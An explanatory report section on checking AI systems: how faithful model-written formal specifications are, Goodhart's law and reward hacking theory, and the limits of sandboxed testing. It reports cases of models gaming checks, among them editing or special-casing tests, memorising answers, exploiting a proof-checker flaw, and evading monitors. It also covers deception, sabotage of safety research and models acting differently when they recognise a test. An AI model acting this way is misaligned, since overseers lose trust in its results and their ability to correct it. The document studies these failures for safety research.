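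An evaluation that checks only outputs will miss an overly strict precondition. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with several specifications for the simple requirement that a program, given an integer x, return any larger integer y. The paper uses the inputs −1, 0 and 1, each with two correct outputs (x + 1 and x + 2) and two wrong ones (x and x − 1).

| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
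|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| None | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| False | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The specification in the last row has the precondition "false". No input satisfies that precondition, so every program meets the specification, yet its postcondition gets perfect scores. The specification would also pass *type-checking*, in which a compiler confirms that a specification is well formed. Nair and colleagues designed these cases to show that the error is possible, and did not measure how often models make it.

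### Specifications for contest problems

Agarwal and colleagues measured how often AI agents write faithful specifications. Their 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and the agents write in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each agent receives the problem statement, the verifier, its documentation and three examples that the specification should accept. It may spend up to 75 minutes and $2.50 on each task. The researchers check each specification on an average of about 230 cases. When the verifier cannot settle a case, they turn the specification into a runnable program to check it. A specification counts as correct only if it classifies every case correctly.

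Cases that a specification should accept are easy to find because the contest site has official tests with correct answers. Most of the cases it should reject come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. When a hack succeeds, the broken program's output is a particularly good test of a postcondition because a plausible program actually made that mistake.

| Model | Passes every case it should accept | Passes all cases |
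|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Three open-weight models passed between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent of the tasks. Without the cases that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3 Codex would have looked almost as good as Gemini.

In one task, a program has to split a range of numbers into pairs whose members share no factor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, so its specification accepted the pair 3 and 6. In another task, the program has to find the best rectangle, by a given measure, that a set of sticks can form. The model defined a formula for comparing two rectangles but never used it, so its specification accepted any rectangle the sticks could form.

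Misunderstanding the problem does not explain most of these errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly and that had a single right answer for every input. The model was also inconsistent across three attempts at all 581 tasks, succeeding at least once on 75.6 per cent but all three times on only 34.8 per cent.

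Adding test cases lowers the scores quickly at first, but the effect levels off after about 25 to 50 cases of each type. More cases from the same sources would probably reveal few further errors, but this plateau is not evidence about errors that no contestant thought to exploit.

### Asking a model to judge

When test cases are lacking, one can ask a model whether a specification matches its requirement. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications. It accepted 49 (26 per cent) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test, though some of these may contain errors that the tests missed.

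Amster and colleagues suspect that showing a judge the requirement biases it. A judge told that a specification is supposed to be about sorting may overlook a clause that is missing or wrong. In their tool, claimcheck, one model therefore translates the specification into plain English without being given the requirement, and a second model, the judge, compares this translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the contract removes the last. The contract has only one wrong index and looks right at a glance, but the translation describes "all elements except the last one", which makes the mismatch obvious.

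To evaluate the tool, the team assembled 3,234 pairs of requirement and specification in four formal languages. These include the 182 faulty pairs in Dafny, all of which pass verification. The usual way to make a faulty pair is to alter one half of a correct one, but a judge could then score well just by noticing signs of editing. The team therefore rewrote the specification in about a third of the pairs without changing its meaning, for example by adding a double negation.

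The score is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications that the judge accepts and the percentage of faulty ones that it rejects, so guessing would score about 50. A single model that saw both texts scored 79.6 to 84.0, depending on the language, and claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher. Part of this advantage came from better instructions, because the gap narrowed to between 4.2 and 6.0 points when the single model received the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors as claimcheck's judge.

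Most of the remaining gain came from the judge rejecting fewer faithful specifications. On the Lean pairs, the share of faulty specifications it caught fell from 95.9 to 88.4 per cent. For anyone mainly worried about false assurance, this is a worse result, even though the average went up.

The team also changed parts of the tool to see which ones mattered:

- Letting the translator see the requirement cost 0.8 to 3.0 points overall, and the share of faulty specifications caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This is good evidence for the suspected bias.
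- Showing the judge the formal specification alongside the translation cost 1.4 to 4.5 points.
- Removing the translation from that version, so that the judge compared the requirement with the specification directly, cost a further 2.8 to 6.0 points.

Stronger judges benefit less from claimcheck. In the version where the judge also sees the specification, claimcheck raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by up to 27.5 points over a single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call, and once it had the list of hints, adding the translation changed its score by less than a point.

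The benchmark may be too easy to tell good judges apart, because most of the faulty specifications in two of the languages just negate the correct one. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements, in which back-translation did clearly worse than asking a model directly. It is still uncertain how much back-translation helps with the errors that models make on their own.

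### Mistakes that the checks share

Agreement among several checks is reassuring only if they would not all make the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to formalise the small task of returning the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Eight of the answers contained the same error, allowing −1 even when such a position exists. Only five were right, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

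To reduce shared errors, they have the model write the specification in two specially constructed formal languages that force it to structure the answer differently. They accept a result only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. On a benchmark of fairly simple tasks, voting accepted a specification for 73 per cent of tasks, although the model's initial answers included a right one for only 39 per cent. The two-language method accepted specifications for 30 per cent of tasks, but those were right more often. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25.2 per cent for two answers in an ordinary formal language.

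Sometimes the disagreement is useful. One task is to determine whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, with no mention of the empty word. Under all ten answers in one language, the empty word counts as occurring, while under eight of the ten in the other language, it does not. Neither reading is a mistake, so the user has to choose between them.

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs two forms of the same postcondition in Lean, a logical statement suited to proofs and a program that can run on test cases. For "y is not prime", the logical statement might say that some a and b above 1 multiply to y, while the program tries each candidate in turn. If the two are proved to agree, the program's test results also apply to the logical statement. The team used those results, along with model judges, as a training reward. Their trained 27-billion-parameter model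 wrote an acceptable specification at the first attempt for 65.7 per cent of 300 problems, compared with 57.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5, the best of the general-purpose models they tried.

The proof cannot detect a misunderstanding that both forms share. An expert who reviewed the reference specifications and programs for these 300 problems found errors in 21, including nine shared misunderstandings, although all had passed the tests and the model judges. Reviewers also examined 100 accepted specifications from the models trained for this exact task and confirmed 90 of them.

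Faulty code can also mislead a model that is writing a specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models requirements, each paired with a faulty C program, without saying that the programs were faulty. Each model wrote a specification that matched the requirement, as far as tests could establish, for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. In 185 cases across the three models, the faulty program passed verification against the model's specification. The specification had copied the program's error in 111 of these cases and was too weak in the other 74.

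Such copying tends to make verification easier. One correct program in the study computes 2n(n − 1) + 1, and proving that it meets a specification with the same formula is trivial. A specification that followed the requirement's step-by-step definition was probably closer to the intent, but the automatic prover could not handle it. A tool that keeps whichever specification verifies will therefore tend to select specifications that describe the code rather than what the user asked for.

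The reference answers used in these measurements also contain errors. Nair and colleagues found a published reference specification for the area of a triangle that restricts the answer only when the base is 0, so it accepts 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3. Test failures can be just as misleading. In their tests, 469 of the models' specifications did not pass, but in 357 of those cases the testing software itself had reported an error.

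### Which way the numbers mislead for alignment

The measured error rates are probably too pessimistic for the simplest alignment properties. "Never send data to this address" is shorter than most contest problems, and a specification of it can be useful even if R_spec and R_intent differ. If the rule also blocks a few harmless messages, the user loses some convenience but is still protected. Many of the benchmark failures would also be harmless in practice. Of the 245 tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex failed, 54 failed because the specification did not compile, so nobody would rely on it. The agents also had a budget of $2.50 and no one to ask, whereas a company that needs ten rules for a widely used assistant can work on them for months and put every doubtful case to the people concerned.

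The same figures are probably too optimistic for honesty, manipulation or harm. Scoring a specification requires labelling cases as acceptable or unacceptable, and people dispute the labels for these properties. Two careful people could disagree about whether "Most people in your position take the insurance" manipulated a particular customer. For the contest problems, a program that checks answers already supplies the labels. A score of 77.8 per cent therefore measures how often a model can translate a requirement that is already precise. An alignment specification can also go wrong at the earlier step of making the requirement precise, which these benchmarks do not measure.

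Longer specifications are harder to get right. These benchmarks all use single functions or theorems, and Lahiri lists the move to real systems as an open problem, asking what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. *The Specification Spectrum*, a blog post on AI-written software, argues that the full specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program. If each clause were right 99 per cent of the time and errors were independent, a specification of 200 clauses would be entirely right only about 13 per cent of the time.

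Tests would probably also find a smaller share of the errors for alignment properties. The hacks exist because contestants had a reason to break each other's programs and a referee to confirm when they succeeded. Few alignment properties have a comparable collection of cases, so a weak specification is more likely to look faithful. An average over test cases can also understate the damage from a gap, because random tests may almost never reach a gap that an AI trained to satisfy the specification could find and use routinely.

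## What happens when an AI is optimised against a checkable proxy

Training an AI to score well on a specification or test suite favours any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that exploits gaps in the specification. A proxy that tracks intent well on ordinary behaviour can therefore track it badly on the behaviour that training selects. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How badly a proxy fails depends on the kind of errors it makes and on how strongly the AI is optimised against it.

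### Score, value and error

Suppose an email assistant drafts many replies to one message, and a program scores each draft. The score U is the draft's real value to the user, V, plus the program's error, X:

U = V + X

Let V and X be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A draft that scores 4 then has an expected value of 2, because V and X have the same distribution and equal weight in the sum, so on average each contributes half of the score. About one draft in 430 scores 4 or more. Such drafts are on average better than a typical draft, but only by half their score.

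With normal errors, a higher score always means a better draft on average. This may not hold if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. The last column of the table uses a common heavy-tailed error, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
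|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, expected value peaks at about 1, for scores of around 3, then falls back towards the average of 0 as scores rise further. Fewer than one draft in 10²³ has a value of 10 or more, while about one in 7,000 has an error of 20 or more. A draft that scores 20 is therefore nearly always an ordinary one with a large scoring error.

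*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a broad class of distributions. The proof assumes that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, and X has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) while V's tail is much lighter. As the required score rises, the expected V of whatever meets it approaches V's overall average. If X's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit.

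The reassuring half of this result depends heavily on independence. Suppose the program scores very good and very bad drafts perfectly, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on drafts whose value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of value and are not heavy-tailed. Yet a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre draft with a large error than from an extraordinary draft, so expected value never grows without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because among the mediocre drafts the better ones need slightly smaller errors.)

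### Staying close to a base model

Developers try to limit this problem by keeping the trained model close to the one they started with. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they train a reward model on people's judgements, and then adjust a language model to maximise

E[U] − β × KL

Here E[U] is the average reward, and KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the model near the base model, in the hope that the reward model is accurate there.

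Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping a policy close to the base model does not always limit its average reward. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence from the base model below ε. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does for language models.

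For example, suppose the rewards follow the t-distribution from the table. A new model copies the base model, except that one in 10,000 of its answers has a reward above a million. This raises the average reward by about 150, with a divergence from the base model of only about 0.003. If the rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08. The user gains almost nothing from the new model, because 9,999 of every 10,000 answers are as good as before.

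The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, which may or may not increase the real value. Capping the reward also rules out the construction. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random texts with each, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards and found none high enough to matter. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that pushing a reward model's score too high makes outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that are not independent of value.

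*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case from 2026 that shows how such an error can spread. OpenAI made a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. The models trained with it mentioned goblins more often, OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning mischievous creatures.

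### Which proxies are safe to optimise without limit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe to optimise regardless of how the AI searches. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because the kitchen alone can never outweigh a difference in the other two.

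This safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns an average of 0.5 from both the proxy and the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner, so the owner prefers it even though its proxy score is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward is nearly always hackable. Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, the last condition means that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. Under these assumptions, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

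The proof relies on expected reward being a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Two such functions are like two tilted planes above the same map. Unless both slope in exactly the same direction, some step goes up on one plane and down on the other. The result still holds when the policies are limited to nearly optimal ones, or to nearly deterministic ones.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and they differ in value, any proxy that distinguishes them either ranks them correctly or is hackable.

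The definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it misranks differ in true value by a billionth, or are ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave limited optimisation to future work. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, self-driving cars hack their proxy if traffic ends up worse than with human drivers. By this definition, the email assistant with normal errors never hacks its score, even though the score exaggerates its usefulness.

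### Rewards from tests

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program scores the model's work. The model attempts a task several times, the program runs a test suite or checks a proof, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. The reward is usually just pass or fail, so it can't grow without bound as it does in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. But an attempt that passes by cheating gets the same reward as one that does the task properly.

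A common training method compares each attempt with the average of its group, which makes the pressure to cheat greatest on problems that are too hard for the model. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and one passes by tampering with the tests. The average score is 1/8, so training reinforces the cheating attempt in proportion to 7/8 and discourages each of the others in proportion to 1/8. If the other seven had solved the problem honestly, all eight would have scored 1 and training would have changed nothing.

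*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four small open models in this way on difficult contest problems, with at most ten tests per problem. The researchers used an automatic criterion to label reward hacks, and all 400 of the labelled submissions they inspected by hand were real hacks.

### Passing without doing the task

The frequency of reward hacking has to be measured in experiments, because Nayebi's theorem does not establish that it is inevitable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published some of the first systematic observations of reward hacking in advanced models. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, o3 eventually cheated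 in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder.

On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of 20 runs. The rate was still 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat" to the instructions, and 95 per cent when it asked o3 to use only methods that the designer likely intended. With 20 runs each, these differences mean little, but there is no sign that the instructions worked. Ignorance of the user's intent does not explain the behaviour either, because when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

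It can be hard to tell cheating from an ingenious solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tasks impossible. It changes the tests for coding problems so that they contradict the written requirements, for instance by expecting 5 where the right answer is 4. Models are told to follow the written requirements and to stop and report any faulty tests, so they can pass only by disobeying the instructions.

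GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of tasks from real software projects when one test had a wrong expected answer, and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On short contest problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9 per cent. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

A model can also pass valid tests without building what the user asked for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature, but not a second set that used several features together. For a database, a visible test might cover sorting or grouping, while a hidden test might run a query that needs both.

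Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was larger for bigger programs, and in the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was really a table of memorised test answers. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it may be ordinary bugs, since features that work separately often fail together in honestly written software too. In either case, a user who relies on the visible tests will overestimate how well the program works.

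A model that learns to exploit a faulty test suite may also behave worse in ways that have nothing to do with tests. In a November 2025 study summarised by Rogero, Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack during training became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

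### Measurements from 2026

Several groups have since compared newer models:

- Britain's AI Security Institute looked for actions that broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models it tested attempted some, and The Decoder gives the rates.
- *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and checked whether the final solution relied on them.
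- CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, left solved answers where a model could find them, without expressly forbidding their use, as Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) explains.
- The security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rates and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* the highest.

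| Measurement | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| BAITBENCH | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| CheatBench | 48.2% (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The rows mainly show how much the rate depends on the test. Breaking a stated rule is worse than using an answer that nobody has forbidden, which a person might reasonably do. Even within CheatBench, one Anthropic model cheated in 5 per cent of certain game tasks but in all the knowledge-work scenarios. The AISI figures are lower bounds, because its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

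Gray Swan's results are the best evidence so far that developers can reduce the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 4.1 per cent, far below several competitors released at around the same time. But the 25 scenarios cover few of the ways to cheat, and even a low rate matters when an agent has many chances. An agent that has 100 opportunities to cheat each day and takes 0.8 per cent of them has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once on a given day.

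It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. They did in ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, but they had smaller gaps in SpecBench, and AISI found no clear trend. Task difficulty seems to matter more. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study from November, sought hard problems for training coding agents and found that leading models tended to obtain the answers instead of working them out.

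Cheating can also make a capability measurement useless. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

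### Proof checkers as rewards

A proof checker closes some of the loopholes in a test suite. A sorting program that memorises the answers to 100 tests will pass all of them, but it cannot have a valid proof that it sorts every list. If a person has written a faithful specification and the checker is sound, a model can earn the reward only by producing what the specification requires.

If the specification is too weak, even a perfect checker rewards the wrong program. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. That program is much easier to prove correct than a real sorting algorithm, so training is likely to reach it first and then reinforce it.

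The danger is greater if the model also writes the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can then earn rewards with weak or vacuous specifications, such as one whose precondition no input satisfies. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues found that models often write unfaithful specifications even without this incentive. A developer can remove the incentive by finalising the specification before training starts, but any mistake in it will then affect every attempt.

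Training can also lead a model to exploit flaws in the checker. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to prove theorems, exploited a flaw in a version of Lean that made false proofs appear to succeed. The paper recommends auditing proofs with Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every step. A bug that a human mathematician would never come across can matter a great deal when a model makes millions of attempts and is rewarded for each one the checker accepts.

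### Hidden tests and better instructions

Hiding the tests is the remedy with the clearest experimental support. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and reduced cheating most among models that cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop models from writing code tailored to particular tests.

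Hidden tests stop working if a developer trains against their score or uses it to pick the best of many models, because the score then becomes another proxy. Hidden tests also cannot reveal a failure that neither set of tests covers.

Instructions not to cheat have had mixed results. On contest problems with contradictory tests, changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 per cent, but o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time with the strictest wording. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt against invalid shortcuts reduced the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of that reduction came from a single model. Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person worked better in one experiment by Zhong and colleagues. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

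### Several proxies and less optimisation

Using several proxies helps if their errors are independent. In the normal example, suppose four programs score each draft and the assistant uses their average. An average of 4 implies an expected value of 3.2, up from 2 with one program. But if half the variance of each program's error is common to all of them, adding more programs cannot raise the expected value above 2.67.

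Averages are less useful with heavy-tailed errors, because one very large error can still determine the average. Taking the lowest score is better, because two independent programs would both overrate a draft by 20 or more only about once in 50 million drafts, compared with once in 7,000 for one program. At high enough scores, drafts that scored well only because both programs overrated them would still outnumber excellent drafts. In practice, programs trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, as Dai, Liu and colleagues found when they had a model write specifications in two different formal languages.

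Searching less can also help. With the heavy-tailed error, an assistant that accepted the first draft to score about 3 would do better than one that held out for 20. But finding the right stopping point requires some measure of real value, which the proxy was supposed to replace. With normally distributed errors, stopping early gives up value.

The experiments suggest that limiting search helps somewhat. Across the models in ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent, and honest success from 80 to 83 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches did not close the gap between visible and hidden tests, and often made the worst cases worse. Another approach is to correct the proxy during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy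 optimal for the repaired reward cannot do worse than a chosen reference policy. This guarantees a minimum level of performance, but not that the policy does what people intend.

### Human review

People can recognise cheating that no automatic test anticipated. METR examined suspicious runs by hand, and AISI reviews the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. Manual review takes time, and reviewers first have to find the right transcripts. When METR compared two ways of selecting runs for review, reviewers found five cases of cheating in total, but only two were in runs that both methods had selected.

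Other models can detect some cheating. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the short contest problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger software tasks. Asking the model itself is less reliable. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

A training penalty based on a monitor's verdict discourages only the cheating that the monitor catches, so the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR therefore recommends using detected cases to repair the scoring program instead of penalising the model. Human approval has the same weakness when it serves as the reward. In an early experiment, a simulated claw learned to hover in front of a ball, which made a human observer think it was holding the ball.

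*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what a model learns from cheating, without preventing the cheating itself. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is allowed, so a model that cheats is still following instructions. Rogero reports that this was more successful at preventing the wider misbehaviour Anthropic had observed, but that it has gaps and nobody understands well why it works.

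### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Verifiable rewards are one likely explanation. A proof checker can grade millions of attempts consistently and with little compute. Nobody has a comparable grader for whether advice was wise, and a model trained against an approximate one may learn to exploit its errors.

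The gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on other tasks may be smaller than it looks, because cheating inflates some scores on checkable tasks. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by one Claude model at a popular coding benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to others. But cheating cannot explain the recent AI proofs in mathematics.

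The difference matters for alignment because much of the work is open-ended. METR points out that researchers who want to make AI more capable can measure how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text, while alignment researchers have fewer reliable measures of success. AI systems trained on what can be checked could therefore speed up capability research more than research on keeping the resulting systems safe.

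## How far sandboxed tests cover real use

Suppose a developer closes every loophole in its tests and runs a new model on 100,000 of those tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where mistakes should not affect anyone outside. Even if the model never fails and the tests resemble real use perfectly, it could still fail tens of thousands of times a day once it is on the market.

### The statistics of a clean record

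If a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5 per cent, which is about 3/n when n is large. For 100,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service used a billion times a day could fail 30,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a billion, or one failure a day, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

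Engineers of aircraft and railway software faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. They also show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, unless there are strong independent reasons to trust the program.

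Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce one failure. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not save enough time, because frequent bugs tend to show up early and each later repair improves the program less. For one program, their calculation implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

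According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many tests at once. A company that answers a billion requests a day has enough hardware to run three billion short tests in three days. At a tenth of a cent each, these would cost $3 million. But if each test were an agent's task costing $2.50, the budget Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues allowed for writing one specification, the total would be $7.5 billion. A person or program would also have to judge every result correctly.

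### Four differences between tests and use

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

The *coverage* of a set of tests is the share of real situations about which the tests provide any evidence. If coverage is c, and the developer knows nothing about the remaining situations, the overall failure rate could be as high as

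c × 3/n + (1 − c)

With 100,000 clean tests and 99.9 per cent coverage, this bound comes to about 0.00103, or roughly a million failures a day at a billion uses a day. More tests of the same type would hardly help, because the bound cannot fall below 0.001. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about mathematical arguments, including proofs. They call the probability that an argument's assumptions hold *assumption coverage*, and suggest cautiously assuming that the system is certain to fail whenever those assumptions do not hold.

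Inputs in real use can differ from those in tests. Users write requests that no tester thought of, and attackers change theirs when their first attempts fail. An email assistant that makes no errors when tested on English business mail may still mishandle a medical letter in Welsh.

The tools and stakes can also differ. Testers can give a model an imitation bank, but they cannot safely give it the chance to empty a real account, and it may treat the two differently. Some tests are too pessimistic because developers often switch off a model's standard safeguards to measure what it would do without them, which leaves it less protected than the system customers use. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that results can also change when a question is open-ended instead of multiple-choice.

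Real use can last much longer than a test. Anthropic warns that a model which handles a first message well may respond badly by the fifth, because people who want harmful information tend to escalate gradually. An assistant that has kept notes on its user for three months may be in a state that no one-hour test can reach. Butler and Finelli assume in their calculations that the chance of failure stays constant, and they note that if it changes over a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission.

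Developers can reduce all these differences by making tests more realistic, but the system may still recognise a test and behave differently because of it. The tests can then match real use in every way that matters to the user and still give the wrong result. A tester who sees only how the system behaves in tests cannot tell it from one that behaves well everywhere.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model with this ability might behave unusually well in tests. It might also behave unusually badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences, or it might deliberately score below its true ability.

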